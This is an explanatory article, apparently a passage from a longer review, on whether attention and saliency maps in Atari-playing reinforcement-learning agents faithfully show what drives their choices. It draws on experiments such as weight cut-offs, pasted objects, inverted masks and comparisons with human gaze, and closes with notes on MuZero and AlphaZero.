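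A small network combines the four answers with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, then passes the result to the policy core. The four answers are a bottleneck because together they contain only 736 numbers, while the grid contains 64,800 numbers computed from the screen (540 cells with 120 each).

### What the bottleneck costs

Mott and colleagues compared the agent with two others that had no attention layer. In the table, 100% is a human player's score, and the figures cover 57 games.

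| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |
| No attention, no memory | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
| No attention, with LSTM | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |

So an agent can play Atari very well through this bottleneck. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the two baselines also had a different, deeper vision network.

The results also vary widely between games. In Chopper Command the attention agent scored 12%, against 5,885% for the baseline without memory, and in Battle Zone it scored 2% against 152%. Referees for the NeurIPS conference, where Mott and colleagues presented the agent, asked about such games, and one expected the agent to do at least as well as the baselines everywhere because it could always spread its attention evenly. But spreading attention evenly produces an average of the whole grid, and the baselines have no such averaging step.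 Some games may need more information about the screen than four averages can hold, or training may have gone badly in them, but we can't tell which from the scores.

### What a weight of zero rules out

A head's answer is the sum of A(m)·V(m, c) over all cells *m*. If A(m) is exactly zero for some cell, that cell adds nothing to the sum, so changing its value would not change the head's answer as long as the weights stayed the same.

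This guarantee follows from arithmetic, so it holds for every game and every trained version of the agent. It covers one head at one step. A cell's value is excluded from everything the policy core receives at that step only if all four heads give the cell a weight of zero.

Strictly speaking, the guarantee never applies to this agent, because softmax computes weights from exponentials, which are always positive. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, list this as a limitation of softmax and note that people often set small weights to zero by hand. They propose sparsemax, an alternative that can produce exact zeros. For scores of 4, 0 and 0, it gives weights of 1, 0 and 0. Mott and colleagues kept softmax and report that the weights of unattended areas are very close to zero.

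The guarantee is weaker for weights near zero. In Shi and colleagues' equations, each output of a convolutional LSTM is a number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. If the agent uses this standard form, all 120 numbers in a cell's value lie between −1 and 1, and changing them can move each number in the answer by at most twice the cell's weight. A cell with a weight of 0.001 can therefore move each number by at most 0.002, but a hundred such cells could together move it by 0.2, and the layers after the answer may amplify small differences.

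Both guarantees assume that the weights stay the same, which they usually won't if the screen changes. Keys and values come from the same grid, so a new object normally alters both. If a ghost enters the third cell of the three-cell strip and matches the query well enough to raise that cell's score from 0 to 5, the weights become 0.27, 0.005 and 0.73, and most of the answer now comes from the ghost's cell. One step earlier, that cell had a weight of 0.018, and someone looking at the map could have concluded that the agent was ignoring it, even though the answer depended on the cell being empty.

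A dark region on an attention map therefore means that the values there received little weight, but the agent might still have acted differently if something else had been there.

### Bright cells that contribute little

A cell's effect on the answer depends on its value as well as its weight. Suppose one cell has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.005, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0.5. Both values are within the range of a standard convolutional LSTM. The answer is 0.0045 + 0.05 = 0.0545, and 92% of it comes from the second cell, even though that cell would look dimmer on an attention map.

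Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this kind of mismatch in the language model BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the vector that each weight multiplies and found that the vectors for these tokens were short enough to cancel much of the weight. In the attention head where lengths varied most, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Across all heads, lengths typically varied by only about 22% either side of the average, so ratios like the one in the example are probably unusual.

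Values can also cancel each other. Suppose two bright cells each have a weight of 0.45, with values of 0.8 and −0.8, and a dim cell has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1. The bright cells add 0.36 and −0.36, so the answer is 0.1, the same as if only the dim cell had contributed. To account for this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define

contribution = weight × (length of value ÷ length of answer) × cosine of the angle between them

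The contributions of all cells sum to one, and a cell with a negative contribution counts against the answer. In the example, the contributions are 3.6, −3.6 and 1. The bright cells matter, because removing either would change the answer a lot, but the attention map doesn't show that they oppose each other.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on four language models. They ranked tokens (words or parts of words) by contribution, by raw attention weight and by two measures in between, then set the values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero. If a ranking is good, zeroing its top tokens should make the model's predictions much worse, and zeroing its bottom tokens should hardly affect them. By this standard, contribution did best and raw attention weight did worst.

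Language models stack many attention layers and often give the first token of a text a large attention weight regardless of its content. Mott and colleagues' Atari agent has only one attention layer, and the mismatch between an input's attention weight and its contribution may be much smaller there. They published only the attention weights, although they could have computed the contributions without any new training.

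The mismatch should also be smaller for the part of the answer that encodes position. If the spatial basis pairs each cosine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, its 64-number vector has the same length in every cell, because cos² + sin² = 1. No cell can then dominate that part of the answer through a larger basis vector. The map may therefore be a better guide to which positions the agent receives than to what it receives about the objects there.

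### What one cell can contain

Enlarging the map to the size of the screen gives each cell a patch of about 8 by 8 pixels. The region of the image that can influence the cell, called its receptive field, is considerably larger than that patch. We can compute its size from the layer sizes in the appendix of Mott and colleagues' paper.

The first convolutional layer computes each output from a window of 8 by 8 pixels and moves the window 4 pixels at a time. The next layer combines 4 by 4 of these outputs, so its windows are 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels wide. It moves two outputs at a time, so neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart. The convolutional LSTM combines each cell with its immediate neighbours, which adds 8 pixels on every side. This makes the receptive field in the current frame 36 by 36 pixels, about 20 times the area of the patch. (The paper's main text mentions three convolutional layers,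 but the appendix lists two. A third would make the field larger.) A bright patch on the ball in Breakout may have a high weight because of a nearby brick.

For each cell, the convolutional LSTM also receives its own outputs from the previous step for that cell and its neighbours. Those outputs depended in turn on their neighbours one step earlier, so the region that can influence a cell grows by 8 pixels on every side with each step back in time. For a frame *k* steps old, the region is 36 + 16*k* pixels wide, up to the edges of the screen.

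| Age of the frame | Region that can influence one cell |
|---|---|
| Current frame | 36 by 36 pixels |
| 1 step | 52 by 52 pixels |
| 5 steps | 116 by 116 pixels |
| 12 steps | Whole screen, for a cell in the middle |
| 25 steps | Whole screen, for any cell |

Counting in cells gives the same result. The top and bottom rows of the grid are 26 cells apart. Information can cross one cell per step, starting with the step when it arrives, so it needs 25 further steps. The agent repeats each action for four frames, and the console shows 60 frames a second, so those steps take about 1.7 seconds of play. Mott and colleagues trained the agent on sequences of 50 steps, long enough for training to reinforce such a relay if it helps the agent score.

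A designer could stop the spread by letting each cell receive only its own past output. But when Shi and colleagues made that change in a network that predicted the movement of handwritten digits, its predictions became much worse. The agent faces a similar problem with a moving ball, which leaves one cell and enters the next.

All these numbers are upper limits. Mott and colleagues didn't measure how far information travels in the trained agent, and it may stay close to where it appeared on the screen.

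Similar networks do move information, however. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent built from convolutional LSTMs on several games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later analysed a Sokoban agent with the same design. They found that the numbers at an empty square can encode the direction in which the agent will later push a box across it. The network builds these plans outwards from the boxes and the targets, one square at a time, using the same 3 by 3 windows as the Atari agent. It also copies the agent's next move to every square of the board, in four further sets of numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the agent's move in 99.7% of cases by editing these four sets.

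An attention map laid over this Sokoban network could be badly misleading, because a head could get information about the agent's next move from any square. A bright patch on a wall would not mean that the wall mattered. But the Sokoban agent can spread information much faster than the Atari agent can. It has three convolutional LSTM layers and runs them three times per move. Guez and colleagues also added a shortcut that summarises each layer's output over the whole board and sends the summary to every cell. Mott and colleagues describe no such shortcut in the Atari agent.

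Another example comes from vision transformers, image-recognition networks that divide a picture into patches and let any patch exchange information with any other. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that these networks reuse uninformative background patches for internal computations, which produces misleading bright spots in their attention maps. According to *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), background patches also encode the content of the whole picture. A game's black background would be an obvious place for the Atari agent to store such information, but this is speculation.

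Smaller receptive fields would tie each cell more closely to its patch. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, tried this and got much crisper maps but lower scores. Their design also summed the cells' values over the whole screen, which discards their positions. When they added the same summation to an agent with ordinary receptive fields, its scores fell too, and the agent with small fields outscored it in four of the six games. The summation may therefore have lowered scores more than the small fields did. Mott and colleagues' agent also sums over the screen, but its spatial basis preserves positions. Nikulin and colleagues did not test small receptive fields with such a basis.

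### Information that bypasses the current map

The bottleneck applies only to the current screen. The policy core has its own memory, so an action need not depend on what the heads are attending to at that moment. If a head covered a ghost three steps ago, the policy core could have stored the ghost's position and could now steer the agent away from it while all four maps are bright elsewhere. To find the source of that decision, a viewer would have to search earlier maps without knowing how far back to go.

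The previous reward also reaches the policy core without passing through the attention map. When the ball in Breakout breaks a brick, the agent scores, so the core can register the hit even if no attention head gives the bricks any weight. The previous action could similarly help the agent keep track of where its paddle is.

Mott and colleagues tested how much the agent gains from using its memory to direct attention, but they did not measure how much any of these routes contributes to its choices. They trained one agent with fixed queries and another whose attention weights depended only on the size of each key. Across seven games, the original agent had a median score of 541%, and each of the modified agents had about 275%. Most of the difference came from five games, where it apparently helps that the position of the bright patches depends on what happened earlier. In Enduro all three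 agents scored the same, and in Seaquest, a submarine game, the fixed queries did far better, with 1,436% against 28%. Mott and colleagues suggest that enemies in Seaquest follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. The experiment does not show how often the policy core acts directly on something it remembers.

### Cutting off the dim cells

Mott and colleagues checked whether the agent was collecting information from the many cells with small weights. While the trained agent played, they set every weight below a tenth of the head's highest weight to zero and scaled up the rest so that they summed to one. They ran the agent 15 times with this cut-off and 15 times without it in each of four games.

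| Game | Score with the cut-off, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

They concluded that the cut-off did not hurt the agent's performance and that looking at the maps can indicate "what information is being used". No game shows a clear loss, but the uncertainties are wide. The Breakout result is compatible with no loss or with a loss of about a quarter.

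This is good evidence against one of the gaps. If dim cells with large values had supplied most of the answers, as in the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, removing them should have badly damaged the agent's play. The cut-off also makes the guarantee exact, because the removed cells have zero weight, so their values contribute nothing.

The test is less informative about heads that spread their attention widely, which Mott and colleagues found alongside heads that concentrate on a few cells. If a head's weights all lie between 0.001 and 0.003, the cut-off is 0.0003 and removes nothing. Cells above the cut-off also keep their wide receptive fields and anything the convolutional LSTM has carried into them, so the test identifies which cells the agent needs but not which parts of the screen.

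Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran a complementary test in which they removed the elements that a measure ranked highest. Mott and colleagues didn't report what happened when they removed the bright cells. The agent might have played much worse, or it might have coped by using its memory and the information in neighbouring cells.

### A fish where none should be

Enemies in Atari games appear at regular times and places, so an agent could learn to attend to the right spot and fire at the right moment without reacting to what is on the screen. To rule this out, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish, one of the enemies in Seaquest, into the image the agent received. The fish came from the left at the start of the game, which never happened in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent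 turned back and fired again. A referee of their paper found this "extremely convincing".

It is convincing evidence that the agent reacts to the fish. Combined with the wiring, it also supports the stronger conclusion that the attention layer was part of the cause. The agent could not have remembered a fish that had never appeared there, and hitting it earned no reward, so information about the fish must have reached the policy core through the heads' answers.

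The experiment doesn't establish that the agent fired because of its attention to the fish. The fish may have changed the values of the cells around it, and one of those cells may have supplied the information. A direct test would leave the fish on the screen, set the attention weights over it to zero and check whether the agent still fired. Mott and colleagues changed the image instead of the weights, and they describe one sequence rather than a success rate over many trials.

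### Comparing the maps with blurred screens

Mott and colleagues also compared their maps with those from the post-hoc blurring method. They let the agent play for more than 200 frames, then gave it the last frame repeatedly, each time with a blur in a different place. They measured the importance of each place as half the squared change in the policy. For example, if a blur changes the probabilities of two moves from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5, the importance is 0.01. They did the same for the agent's forecast of future reward.

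In an example from Ms. Pacman, the places where blurring affected the policy were close to the player and coincided with one head's bright region. The places where blurring affected the forecast coincided with another head's bright region, which extended further along the paths of the maze. Because the blurring method does not use the attention weights, this agreement is useful evidence that pixels in the bright regions affected what the agent computed and that the heads had different roles.

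The blur affected only the last frame, so the comparison could not detect information the agent remembered from earlier frames. Mott and colleagues judged the agreement by eye in examples and did not measure it over whole games. They conclude from this agreement that the second head contributes directly to the forecast. Switching off that head would have tested this more directly.

The two methods should also disagree in some situations. In Breakout and Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues noticed bright spots in the attention map where a ball or bullet was about to pass. They call these "trip wires", because the agent moved when the object reached the spot. Until then the spot may be plain background, and blurring plain background changes nothing. The attention map could therefore show that the agent is waiting for something when the blurring method would not.

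But a bright spot could also appear in front of a moving ball because the head follows the ball slightly inaccurately, or because the convolutional LSTM has carried information about the ball into the next cell. Atrey and colleagues later listed the Breakout trip wire among the claims that had no follow-up experiment. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not tell "the whole story", though they maintain that the maps expose some of the agent's strategies. To confirm a trip wire, a researcher would have to change the ball's path and check whether the agent still moves when the ball reaches the bright spot.

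## Whether attention and saliency maps predict what Atari agents do

Using an attention or saliency map to explain an agent's behaviour implies a prediction about which changes to the screen would alter that behaviour. If the map is bright over the ball, moving the ball should change what the agent does, and repainting a corner of the screen where the map is dark should not.

At least two groups have tested whether attention maps predict behavior in Atari agents that have built-in attention over the screen. Mott and colleagues removed the cells that received little attention and pasted a fish into Seaquest, and a Japanese group inverted its agent's attention map in six games. Other researchers have tested post-hoc saliency maps of agents without an attention layer, or have compared maps with human eye movements.

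### Inverting the attention map

*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the Japanese group's agent, Mask A3C, which has a simpler kind of attention. A small layer produces a mask that gives each location a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies its features at that location by that number. The numbers don't have to sum to one, so the whole mask can be bright at once. The agent has one mask for its policy and another for its forecast of future reward.

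While the trained agent played, the researchers replaced every number *m* in the policy mask with 1 − *m*, so a location with 0.9 got 0.1. The table gives average scores over 100 games, and its last column gives the share of the agent's lead over random play that remained after the change.

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random play | Lead that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
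| Ms. Pacman | 5,314 | 194 | 248 | None |
| Space Invaders | 19,213 | 420 | 142 | 1.5% |
| Beamrider | 27,671 | 2,064 | 357 | 6% |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 | 14% |
| Seaquest | 6,702 | 281 | 83 | 3% |

A version of the agent with only a policy mask did about as badly. The paper concludes that the bright areas are useful for choosing high-scoring actions.

The collapse shows that the agent depends on its mask, but it is weaker evidence that the agent depends on the places the mask highlights. Suppose a mask were 0.9 everywhere and so highlighted nothing. Inverting it would shrink every feature to a ninth of its usual size. The later layers would never have received such small inputs in training, so the agent would probably play badly. The real masks did vary across the screen, but unfamiliar inputs may still explain some of the collapse. A useful control would be to dim the bright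 locations in some games and an equal number of randomly chosen locations in others, but the paper reports no such comparison.

The researchers also edited the picture in Seaquest, where the player's submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Shortly before the agent refilled its oxygen, they pasted in a full gauge. The policy mask was immediately dark over the gauge. The submarine kept rising for two of the frames shown and then dived. In another example, they pasted back a fish that the agent had just destroyed. Both masks became bright over the fish, and the agent attacked it.

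Someone who saw the policy mask go dark over the gauge could have guessed that the submarine would soon turn round. But they could also have concluded that the gauge no longer mattered, when in fact the submarine dived because the gauge read full. Each edit is a single example and, like the fish test by Mott and colleagues, changed the picture rather than the attention.

### Attention over stored keys

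*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2019) describes an Atari agent that attends to learned keys rather than regions of the screen. The agent turns the latest frames into a latent state of 256 numbers. For each joystick action it has 20 keys, also lists of 256 numbers, each with a fixed value between −25 and 25. The better a key matches the latent state, the more weight it gets. The agent estimates an action's worth as the weighted average of its keys' values. If three keys for "right" have values of 20, 5 and −10 and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the estimate is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14. A map of these weights shows how much reward the agent predicts for each action and how certain the estimate is.

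Annasamy and Sycara trained a decoder alongside the agent to redraw the screen from the latent state, then gave it the keys to find out what they stood for. In Ms. Pacman, the keys with a value of 25 decoded into mazes with yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara took the blobs to be Pacman, and suggested that the agent had memorised positions and moves right whenever Pacman is at one of the places shown for "right". The Space Invaders pictures seemed to show particular arrangements of the player's cannon and the alien ships.

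If the pictures show what the agent responds to, we should be able to predict its next action by finding the pictures that most resemble the current screen. Annasamy and Sycara automated this by measuring the cosine similarity between the screen and every decoded picture. They used the similarities in place of the agent's own attention weights and calculated which action would then score highest. In Ms. Pacman, the calculated action matched the agent's real action at most 30.76% of the time, or at most 19.87% with small greyscale screens. There are nine actions, so random guessing would match about 11% of the time.

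Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, though. Three of the nine actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves, so the most common one made up more than a fifth. Someone who always guessed that action would have done about twice as well as chance without looking at any pictures.

Annasamy and Sycara point out that the decoder may be at fault. It was trained to redraw real screens from their latent states and never received a key during training, so the pictures of the keys depend on how well it handles unfamiliar input. With another type of decoder, the pictures contained almost no objects and agreement fell to 16.8%. The comparison of whole screens is also weak, because Pacman fills so few pixels that two screens with Pacman in different places score as nearly identical. A score of 31% could mean that the agent had not memorised positions, that the decoder drew them badly or that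 the comparison missed them.

Two further tests did not depend on the decoder's accuracy. Annasamy and Sycara placed an extra pellet next to a route that the Ms. Pacman agent had followed in training. The agent went past it and kept making the moves it had learned. Because its attention weights indicated high confidence as it did so, Annasamy and Sycara think the latent state probably did not encode the pellet. In Space Invaders, the agent usually cleared a triangular formation of ships by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the formation upside down, the agent still shot from the far left and failed to clear it.

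The upside-down formation is stronger evidence of a weakness than the pellet, which an agent might skip because the detour isn't worth it. Both are hand-made examples without a success rate, but the ideas for them came from the decoded pictures, so the pictures helped to find a weakness even though they were poor at predicting single moves.

When Annasamy and Sycara gave the redrawing task 10 or 100 times its usual weight in training, the pictures were clearer but the agent's Ms. Pacman score fell by about 45%.

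### Which claims had been tested

The survey by Atrey and colleagues indicates how rare such tests were. It groups the 46 claims by the kind of map they were based on. Gradient maps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and object maps show how the output changes when a whole object is removed.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explained behaviour | Claims tested further |
|---|---|---|---|
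| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The two tested claims in the "object" row are Annasamy and Sycara's claims about the pellet and the formation. Their agent does have an attention mechanism, so the zero in the last row applies only to attention over the screen. The third tested claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. The researchers who made this claim tested it by letting the agent play, and it mostly died of suffocation.

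Five of the nine attention claims come from Mott and colleagues and four from Nikulin and colleagues. The survey's appendix marks all nine as untested and does not mention the pasted fish. This seems slightly harsh, because one of the claims is that the agent attends to enemies and other things that matter for the task, with Seaquest as the example, and the fish test used an enemy in Seaquest. Even if we count that test as a follow-up, the other eight claims had none.

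Some claims could not be tested as worded. One says that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are bright on the saliency map, so the agent has learned to represent something specific, which leads to a specific behaviour.

### Moving the bricks and changing the score

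Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using a rebuilt version of the games in which they could set the position of every object. Their agents were plain convolutional networks with no attention layer, and all the maps were post-hoc.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims for the gap, or tunnel, in the bricks. When they shifted the whole wall sideways, the region around the tunnel became dimmer if the wall moved left and brighter if it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained this, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was, not just on there being one.

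This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. But Atrey and colleagues measured only how the map changed, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels.

The second test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The game always runs the same way, so an agent could use the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 games for 1,000 steps each. The agent earned less reward, especially when the number jumped around, but the score stayed about as bright on the map as before. The table shows the correlation between changes in reward and changes in the score's brightness.

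| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blurring maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Same number for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.12 | −0.09 |

The correlations listed for gradient maps range from 0.26 to 0.29. Even at the highest, brightness accounts for only about 8% of the variation in reward. Part of the correlation may be an artefact of how Atrey and colleagues handled early deaths. When an agent died early, they set the brightness to zero for the remaining steps and kept the reward at its last value, so an early death lowered both.

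However, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, and tampering with the score did harm the agent's play. The map could not show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most damage.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies close to it, because nearby enemies looked brighter. In the blurring maps, enemies did tend to be brighter when they were closer. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. In the object maps, moving the enemies had no significant effect. Something else that tends to happen when enemies are near must have made them brighter.

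### What carries over to built-in attention

None of these figures applies directly to an agent with an attention layer. Post-hoc methods that blur part of the screen show the agent an image the game never produces, so its response may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily plays. An attention layer avoids this problem because it computes its weights from the real screen.

But inferring a strategy from a bright area is just as uncertain. Nikulin and colleagues made the same claim about tunnels, using attention maps built into their agents. In Breakout, one agent attended to the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, which they took as a sign that the agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. They suggested that another agent had no concept of a tunnel and simply aimed wherever it had already broken bricks. Both explanations fit a bright patch at the gap. Moving the gap,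 as Atrey and colleagues did, and recording where the ball goes would help to decide between them.

Such tests are harder on agents with a memory, such as Mask A3C and Mott and colleagues' agent. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well on them, because the agent may remember earlier changes. A researcher could avoid this by restoring the agent's memory along with the saved game before each change.

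Researchers who work on language models had a similar dispute in 2019. Won (2026) summarises it in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*: Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights could be altered without changing a model's predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter refined that claim without overturning it. Won also tested a detector of fake speech that attends to 13 layers of a speech network, removing the layers one at a time to check whether those with the most attention mattered most. The result depended on the kind of speech. The correlation between attention and importance was 0.62 for recordings played back through a loudspeaker and −0.28 for computer-generated speech, though the second figure is hard to distinguish from zero with only 13 layers. For computer-generated speech, switching off the attention component's output even reduced the error rate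 by 0.67 percentage points. The attention map was highly stable when Won resampled the data, so a map can be stable without showing which layers matter most.

### A case where the maps did predict failure

Post-hoc maps can support good predictions when researchers use them to answer a simpler question. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment on ten Breakout agents trained with each of four common methods (DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO). The researchers added up the map's brightness over each kind of object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the totals over 50 screens rather than interpreting single frames. Every agent got the same screens, so a bias in the mapping method, such as one towards large or colourful objects, would affect them all similarly.

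By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the total in DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. This suggests that a change to the bricks should harm the first two much more. The researchers changed the bricks' colour and measured

Δr = (score after the change − normal score) ÷ normal score

A value of −1 means that the agent scores nothing, and 0 that the change makes no difference. The result approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN and was about 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. No agent's score changed measurably, so DQN and QR-DQN were not simply fragile. Three other ways of computing the maps also showed that these two agents relied heavily on the bricks.

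DQN and QR-DQN are closely related, and both learn from a large store of past experience, which the study links to their focus on bricks. The comparison is therefore closer to one between two families of agents than between four independent methods. Still, the maps predicted which family would fail, even though a QR-DQN agent normally scored about as well as an A2C or PPO agent.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In each of 100 trials, an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had been brighter in their maps, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. In one variant, hitting the second ball earned nothing, but it still received some attention and the agents sometimes hit it.

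These predictions are more modest than the claim about tunnels, because they concern which objects an agent depends on, not what it is trying to do with them. Atrey and colleagues' Amidar result fits this pattern, since the score highlighted by the saliency map did matter. Their Breakout agent was also an A2C agent, and A2C agents barely reacted to recoloured bricks here, so the wall of bricks may never have had much influence on where the agent aimed.

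### Why likeness to human gaze is a different question

Many researchers also check maps by comparing them with where people look when they play. Nikulin and colleagues did this with a public collection of eye-tracking recordings. One of their measures, normalized scanpath saliency, rescales a map so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, then averages the rescaled values at the points where players looked. If a map has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a player looks at a point with a value of 0.35, that point counts as 1.5. A random map would score about 0.

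Two of their agents illustrate how little this measure has to do with playing strength. One uses their own main attention design, and the other is based on the Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network but has no memory.

| Agent | Breakout score | Breakout likeness | Enduro score | Enduro likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | 624 | 0.51 | 5,094 | 1.59 |
| Design without memory | 601 | 1.34 | 2,182 | 0.59 |

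In Breakout, the two agents' scores differed by far less than the standard deviation of about 200, but one agent's maps were far more human-like. In Enduro, the other agent's maps were more human-like. Nikulin and colleagues found no design whose maps were consistently the most human-like across games.

Likeness to human gaze measures how closely a map matches a person's eye movements, not what drives the agent's choices, so the Breakout map with a score of 1.34 is not necessarily the more accurate explanation. If an agent plays by watching the displayed score, as the Amidar agent partly did, a faithful map has to be bright there, even if people rarely look at it. A map that highlighted the player's figure instead would look more human but would be wrong. The two Breakout agents may have used different information, in which case both maps could be faithful. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues,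 2026) separately measures "alignment", a match with the regions that ought to matter, and "faithfulness", the influence of attention on the decision.

How closely an agent's saliency map resembles human gaze is somewhat related to its skill. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the predictions of a human gaze model with saliency maps made by blurring parts of the screen, using agents without an attention layer. The average correlation over six games rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it, and within each game it tended to rise with the score. Even the untrained agents' maps were somewhat human-like, because bright or colourful objects affect an untrained network too.

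Guo and colleagues also varied how much the agents valued distant rewards. In Breakout, when an agent valued them almost as much as immediate ones, its maps were brightest over the number of lives left. People rarely look there because they can remember the number. The maps looked less like human gaze because the agent had different priorities, and a faithful map should reflect that difference.

For each game, Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult exploration game, the agent's maps in these frames were less human-like than usual, and one did not highlight an enemy that the gaze model highlighted. In Ms. Pacman and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual. In one frame, the map highlighted both Pacman and a nearby ghost, as the gaze model predicted, and the agent then ran into the ghost. Guo and colleagues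 interpret this as correct perception followed by a bad decision. In these two games, anyone who took a more human-like map as a sign of sensible play would have been misled in the frames before the agent died.

Gaze doesn't fully show what information people use. In *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained agents that received only 16% of the features computed from the screen. Some agents received features chosen by predicting where a person would have looked over the previous three seconds, and they played poorly in all six games. Others received features chosen by a separate network that had learned which ones best predict a human player's next action. These agents did better than agents with the full screen in three games, about as well in one and slightly worse in two.

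The gaze predictions often left out the player's own car in Enduro and the cannon in Space Invaders. A person can track both through peripheral vision or memory, but an agent that receives only the gazed-at regions cannot see them. Krauss and Yairi's masks come from human play, not from an agent's attention layer, and other ways of supplying gaze information might have worked better than cutting out the rest of the screen. Still, their results suggest that a map could match human gaze perfectly and omit something the player was using.

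## Which kinds of structure constrain what an agent computes

People mean three things by an agent's structure. The first is wiring that keeps certain information from reaching a part of the agent. For example, Krauss and Yairi's agents could not use the parts of the screen that their masks removed, whatever anyone called the masks. The second is a training loss that rewards a part for containing something, such as a readable board. The third is a part's name, which only describes what the part is supposed to do.

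MuZero's search has all three kinds of structure. Everything it computes about a position must come from the encoder's latent state, which is a hard limit. The training loss rewards accurate predictions, and the name "dynamics network" suggests that the network predicts future boards.

### What each kind can guarantee

A hard limit on what an agent computes follows from its wiring, so it holds for every input and every trained version of the agent. *Prism* (2026) describes Go agents with a very tight limit, playing on a 7 by 7 board. A trained network turns positions into lists of 128 numbers, and a standard algorithm sorts these lists into clusters. A new policy then learns to play knowing only which cluster the current position belongs to. Two positions in the same cluster must lead to the same move probabilities, even if a point is empty in one and occupied in the other. With 64 clusters,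 for example, the policy would receive at most 6 bits of information about the board (2⁶ = 64). The limit doesn't determine what the positions in a cluster have in common, so someone has to examine them to find out.

Limiting how many numbers can pass through is a much weaker constraint, because a single number can hold a lot of information. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) forced the internal representations of Atari agents through a fixed number of dimensions. In the shooting game Phoenix, 8 dimensions were too few, but performance recovered with 128. This shows roughly how many dimensions the agent needs, but not what information it stores in them.

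Neither a part's name nor its training loss guarantees what it contains, but if researchers measure a low loss, the part probably has the rewarded content on inputs like the ones they measured. Guei and colleagues' decoders, for instance, redrew recent games better than games from early in training. The consistency losses in MuZero's successors are limited in the same way. Unless a loss penalises extra content, the part may also contain other things.

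### Exact boards, learned values

AlphaZero searches with the real rules, so every board in its search tree is correct, however unusual the starting position. The tree can't contain an illegal move or a game that continues after checkmate.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the policy and values guiding the search come from a neural network, not from the rules. Suppose the search follows a line of ten moves and the network gives the final position a value of 0.7. That value is a forecast. If the position is really a draw, worth 0, the search may choose the wrong move even though every board in its tree is correct. The rules supply the value only where a line reaches the end of the game.

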